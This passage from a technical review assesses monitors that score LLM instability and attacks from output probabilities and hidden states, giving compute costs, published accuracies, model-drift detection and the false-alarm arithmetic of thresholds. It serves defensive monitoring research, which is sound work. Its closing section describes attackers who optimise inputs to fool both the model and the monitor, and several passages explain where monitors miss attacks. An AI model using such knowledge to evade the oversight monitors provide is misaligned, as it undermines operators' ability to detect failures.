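In the table, a pass is one run of the input through the network, K is the number of perturbed copies, and R is the number of rounds of power iteration.

| Measure | Extra passes | Extra memory | Access | Clean reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, entropy, or change between token distributions | None | Negligible | Output probabilities | No |
| Exact distance to a tie, or Token Constraint Bound | None, but one or two more multiplications by the output matrix | Negligible | Final hidden state and output matrix | No |
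| Probe on one hidden state | None | Negligible | One layer's state | No, but needs labelled training examples |
| K perturbed copies | K | Up to K more caches | Embeddings or hidden states | No, the user's own input is the reference |
| Power iteration on the Jacobian | About 2R | Intermediate values from every layer | Weights and derivatives | No |
| EPGS | About 2, once the answer exists | Two gradients for the last block | Weights and embeddings | No |
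| Displacement caused by an edit | 1 | One more set of states | Hidden states | Yes |
| CKA and other drift scores | One per reference prompt, at intervals | Saved states | Hidden states | Yes, from an earlier version of the model |

Perturbing the user's own input avoids the need for a clean version, but it can only show that a further change would alter the answer, not that an earlier change already has. If an attack has pushed the hidden state deep into the stable region of a wrong answer, small perturbations won't change that answer, and the score will indicate stability despite the attack.

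The final-state distances take little extra computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output matrix contains about 7% of the weights that the model multiplies for each token, so the exact distance to a tie adds about 7% to the arithmetic wherever a monitor computes it. The Token Constraint Bound of Liu and colleagues needs two such multiplications, but a monitor can skip most unlikely tokens because they contribute so little. If the only possible answers are A to D, the exact distance needs six distances between answer vectors, which developers can compute in advance.

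Each round of power iteration needs two products with the Jacobian, and each product takes about as much arithmetic as a pass through the model, so ten rounds take about 20 passes. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate values from every layer, which serving software normally discards as soon as the next layer has used them.

### Caching, batching and a long prompt

The compute needed for K perturbed copies depends on how much of the normal run they can reuse. As a transformer processes a prompt, its attention layers compute vectors called keys and values for each token. Serving software caches these, so generating the next token requires processing only one new position. In GPT-style models, tokens attend only to earlier positions. A copy with a change at token 7,500 can therefore reuse the cache for the first 7,499 tokens, but if the change is at the first token, almost the whole cache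 has to be recomputed.

This example uses an 8,000-token prompt, a model with 8 billion weights, and ten perturbed copies. Each token needs about two operations per weight, so the normal run takes about 128 trillion operations, ignoring the attention between tokens. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second finishes in 0.32 seconds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.05 gigabytes for the prompt. The added computation and memory are roughly as follows.

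| What the copies change | Positions to recompute | Added time | Added cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings throughout the prompt | 80,000 | 3.2 seconds | 10.5 GB |
| Embeddings of the last 500 tokens | 5,000 | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 GB |
| The last token's state, halfway through the layers | 10, through half the layers | 3 milliseconds | Under 1 MB |

Batching helps only in the last case. When a GPU processes a single token, it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, and it can apply them to ten tokens in about the same time as to one. In a 16-bit format, half of the weights take up 8 gigabytes, which takes about 3 milliseconds to read at 3 terabytes per second. A long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so ten copies of it take ten times as long. A busy server also has less spare arithmetic capacity, because it fills its batches with other users' tokens.

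The option that takes the least compute leaves out instability from the states of earlier tokens. The clean state should also go through the model in the same batch as the perturbed ones, to avoid the rounding differences that Khatri measured.

### Measured costs

Published timings cover reading hidden states better than perturbing them. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a small network that detects unsafe content from a model's hidden states during generation. On Qwen3-8B, it added about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token, including the time to extract the states and return a decision, or a little over a second for 500 tokens. A score computed from a single clean run could take a similar amount of extra time, but a score that also needs K perturbed passes would add the time for those passes.

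Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a general tool for exporting internal states. It copies the chosen values into a separate buffer on the GPU and moves them to ordinary memory in the background, so the model can keep running. This slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8% and a moderately loaded online service by 6% on average. If the model produces values faster than the connection can carry them, the operator has to choose between slowing the model and leaving some requests unmonitored.

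Exporting the states can also change the model's output. At most points in Qwen3-0.6B, the output stayed identical to the last bit. But in bf16, exporting the vectors that determine attention weights changed the output slightly, because it separated steps that the software normally merges. Fast attention code never stores the attention weights, so they were unavailable. A monitor based on Yudin and colleagues' attention bound would therefore need different attention code.

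*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) is a complete detector for image attacks that uses K passes. It makes ten altered views of each picture, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it. It measures how often the predicted class changes and how similar the hidden states remain at an early and a middle layer, then combines these measures with others. The full system separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.921, which fell to 0.881 without the altered views. Boughdiri and colleagues describe the design as suitable for real-time use, but they ran every experiment offline and did not measure latency.

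### Predicting sensitivity from one clean run

A probe could avoid the extra passes by learning which clean hidden states tend to belong to fragile answers. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause* with physics problems. Each problem had four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, and a program checked that the detail couldn't affect the answer. For example, one question about kinetic energy mentioned a laboratory's floor area, which rose from 10 to 80 square metres across the versions. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was only 36% as high at 80 square metres as at 10.

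Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 in any version. They trained a probe to predict sensitivity from the last prompt token's state, before the model generated anything. The probe had an AUROC of 0.747 using one version of the problem and 0.760 using the average state over all four. A classifier based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727, which was not clearly worse. The probe's small lead may also be overstated, because 0.760 was the best result among 28 layers on 135 problems.

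A probe with fixed weights reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 new problems, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail. Some types caused sensitivity much more often than others, so the probe could score well on the pooled problems partly by detecting the type.

### Changes between successive token distributions

Many users have access only to output probabilities. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, designed a score for this case. At each step $t$, they take the model's 50 most likely next tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

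$$I_t = D_t + H_t.$$

$H_t$ is the entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. $D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this step's distribution and the previous step's. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.693, for distributions with no tokens in common. The score for the whole answer is the highest value of $I_t$. Computing this score needs no extra passes, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the answer.

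On the full set of GSM8K maths problems, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.643 and 0.714 in six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, which asks questions about several passages of text, the range was 0.568 to 0.675. These are modest results, and entropy accounts for almost all of them in the one comparison that separates the parts. On 300 maths problems with Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROCs were:

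| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest combined value | 0.657 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 |
| Largest change in entropy | 0.563 |
| Largest divergence | 0.511 |

The 95% interval for the combined score ran from 0.553 to 0.756, so its lead of 0.007 over entropy means very little. Chen and colleagues suggest that the divergence failed because they kept only the top 50 tokens. A simpler explanation is that successive distributions predict different words. A model assigns most of its probability to place names after "The capital of" and to "is" after "The capital of France". The two distributions barely overlap, so $D_t$ is close to its maximum even though nothing has gone wrong. Nearly every answer contains a step like this, so the largest divergence differs little between answers.

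The timing of the peak was more informative. Of 100 answers, those that peaked in the first quarter were right 46% of the time, compared with 14% (two of only 14) for those that peaked in the second half. But a monitor can't use this measure during generation, because it depends on the answer's full length. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first 50 tokens, which a monitor could do during generation, and accuracy still fell from 54% for early peaks to 28% for late ones.

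On the ReClor reasoning questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning it usually ranked correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. The test marked only about 8 of 300 answers correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The marking method probably missed many correct answers, so this result isn't good evidence for or against the score.

The theory connects these distributions to hidden states through two assumptions. The first is that each state changes smoothly with the one before. The second is that every relevant change in the hidden state changes the differences between logits by at least $\sigma_W$ times its length. Chen and colleagues use the second to derive

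$$D_t \ge \frac{\kappa^2\sigma_W^2}{8}\,\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $D_t$ is now computed from the full distributions and $\kappa$ is the lowest sensitivity of softmax, in any direction, along the path between the two sets of logits. This shows that a large movement of the hidden state forces some change in the distribution. A monitor needs the reverse, since it observes the change in the distribution and has to infer the movement. The bound is also extremely weak. $\kappa$ can't exceed 1 divided by the vocabulary size, so with 128,000 tokens, $\kappa^2/8$ is less than one part in 100 billion. Chen and colleagues say that they use the theory only for intuition and not to set thresholds.

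### Ratios of successive hidden-state steps

Even a perfect link to the hidden states would only show how far they move from one token to the next, and they move during normal operation too. The same problem affects a second low-compute substitute, for models that reason in hidden states instead of words. These models feed a hidden state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps before writing an answer.

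Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, in versions of GPT-2 that take six hidden steps. For states $z_1$ to $z_6$, they computed

$$\lambda(t) = \ln\frac{\|z_{t+1} - z_t\|}{\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|}.$$

This is positive when a step is longer than the one before. They use it as a stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent because it doesn't require running the model again. It was negative throughout in CODI and rose sharply at the third step in COCONUT. They conclude that CODI behaves like a stable system and COCONUT like an unstable, expanding one.

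If every step applied the same function to the current state alone, the ratio would be a real gain, because $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ would be two inputs to that function and $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ would be the outputs. But it would be the gain in only one direction. For example, the function might halve the first coordinate and multiply the second by 10. Starting from (8, 0), the next states are (4, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), so each step is half as long as the last and $\lambda$ is −0.69. But starting from (8, 0.001) leads to (1, 1) after three steps, so a perturbation in the second coordinate has grown a thousandfold.

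In a transformer, each step also depends on its position and on the earlier states, so the ratio can be high even when the model isn't sensitive to perturbations. Suppose the hidden state moves to 1, 3, 7 and 15 in turn, wherever it starts. Each step is twice as long as the last, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.69, yet any perturbation disappears after one step. A long step may only mean that the model has started the next part of a calculation.

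Duraipandian and colleagues also tested perturbation directly by adding noise to the input embeddings and repeating the run three times. At the two lower noise levels, hidden states moved further on problems the models got wrong than on those they got right. This test needs the extra passes that the ratio was meant to avoid. To justify using the ratio instead, researchers would have to show that it predicts how far hidden states move under noise on individual problems.

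### Drift in a whole model

A drift monitor checks whether the model itself has changed, whereas the monitors described so far try to flag individual inputs. It runs a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compares the results with a saved reference. An alarm applies to every request the model handles, so it can't show which answers are fragile.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting a change in a model as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed, and a good test raises few false alarms, misses few changes and needs few queries. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses only output probabilities. In 2025, it flagged changes on live commercial services: three to a Hermes 4 model hosted by Nebius between August and October, and one to xAI's Grok 4 between July and October.

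Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes detecting drift from hidden states. The method builds on a stability score called Shesha, which splits the coordinates of the hidden states into two random halves and calculates the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs in each half. The score is how well the two sets of distances agree in rank, averaged over 30 splits. A high score means that the similarities between inputs are much the same whichever half is used.

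The drift experiments, however, use a different quantity. They calculate cosine distances from all the coordinates, once for the reference model and once for the current one, and define drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The paper attributes the method's sensitivity partly to Shesha changing when the hidden states are rotated. This explanation doesn't apply to the drift score because, as *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) points out, rotation leaves these distances unchanged.

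Raju compared 23 pairs of models from 11 families. In 22 pairs, one model was the base version and the other had further training to follow instructions or chat, while the remaining pair was two Pythia models trained on different versions of the same data. Over 200 prompts, the average drift was 25.1% by the new score and 12.9% by CKA, and in the Llama models the new score was about five times as high as CKA's. Because the two scores have different scales, the larger numbers don't support Raju's conclusion that the new score is more sensitive.

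The early-warning test has a similar problem. Raju added increasing noise to 26 models that turn sentences into vectors and set the alarm threshold at 5% drift. The new score reached 5% before CKA in 19 models and tied with it in the other seven. On average, the new score reached the threshold at a noise level of 0.123, compared with 0.136 for CKA. At a noise level of 0.10, the average drift was 5.4% by the new score and 3.9% by CKA, so lowering the CKA threshold to about 3.6% would probably have removed most of the new score's advantage. The new score, CKA and Procrustes distance all had rank correlations of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy.

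Comparing the scores at the same false-alarm rate is fairer. Raju made this comparison on models altered with small sets of extra weights. All three scores had an AUROC of about 0.99, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the new score detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes distance detected 85.4%.

At a fixed threshold, the difference in false alarms was much larger. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 44% of cases, compared with 7.3% for both the new score and CKA. A chart in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for the new score. This is a good reason not to use the same threshold for every measure, but a higher threshold for Procrustes distance would have reduced its false alarms.

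A model with fixed weights doesn't drift on fixed prompts, apart from rounding differences. It changes when somebody retrains, compresses or replaces it. Customers of another company's model are the most likely to be surprised by such a change, but they usually can't see the model's hidden states, so tracking output probabilities is more practical for them.

### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm on individual requests, developers first compute it on calibration data, a set of ordinary requests that they didn't use to design the monitor. To limit false alarms to 1% of ordinary requests, they set the alarm threshold at the value that 1% of the calibration scores exceed. With 1,000 calibration requests, only ten scores lie above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The rate can shift further if people start sending different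 kinds of requests.

A monitor that checks every token needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks each answer once. If each token has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 99% of 500-token answers will trigger at least one. Developers can avoid this by calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each answer.

The delay in computing a measure determines how a system can use it. A system can act on a probe of the prompt before it generates anything. Perturbing all of a long prompt may delay the first word by several seconds. EPGS needs the finished answer, so the system must either withhold that answer or correct it later. After an alarm, the system might try a different wording, pass the request to a stronger model or ask a person to check. Boughdiri and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle that slows down or stops when the detector's uncertainty about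 a traffic sign is too high.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are true cases, and the monitor detects 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

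Most of the scores discussed here are far less accurate than that. If the scores of true cases and ordinary requests follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many of the 1,000 true cases a monitor finds at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| AUROC | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 41 | 9,990 |
| 0.76 | 92 | 9,990 |
| 0.90 | 304 | 9,990 |
| 0.995 | 906 | 9,990 |

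Benchmarks can hide this problem because failures are common in them. Half of the physics problems that Mishra and colleagues labelled for Qwen were sensitive. At that rate, a monitor that detects 90% of sensitive problems and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be correct in 99% of its alarms.

A first check that needs little computation can make a more demanding second check practical by limiting how many requests need it. Running ten perturbed copies of each of the 10,890 flagged requests adds about 11% to the number of passes, whereas doing so for all million requests would add 1,000%. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. Errors are unlikely to be independent when both checks measure uncertainty in the same model, though, and the second check can't recover cases that the first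 one missed.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for an input that produces the desired output and also keeps the score below the threshold, so developers need to test the monitor against attacks that aim to do both. A monitor that detects attacks designed only to fool the model may still miss these. Boughdiri and colleagues tested attacks made for other networks and unfamiliar combinations of attacks, but they don't report any optimised against the detector's own scores.

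None of these papers documents a live service that monitors hidden states for instability, though companies may do this without publishing it. Yu and colleagues say that real-time use of internal states is limited because serving software was not designed to provide them. The nearest documented case is tracking commercial models through their output probabilities, which detects changes to a model rather than fragile answers.
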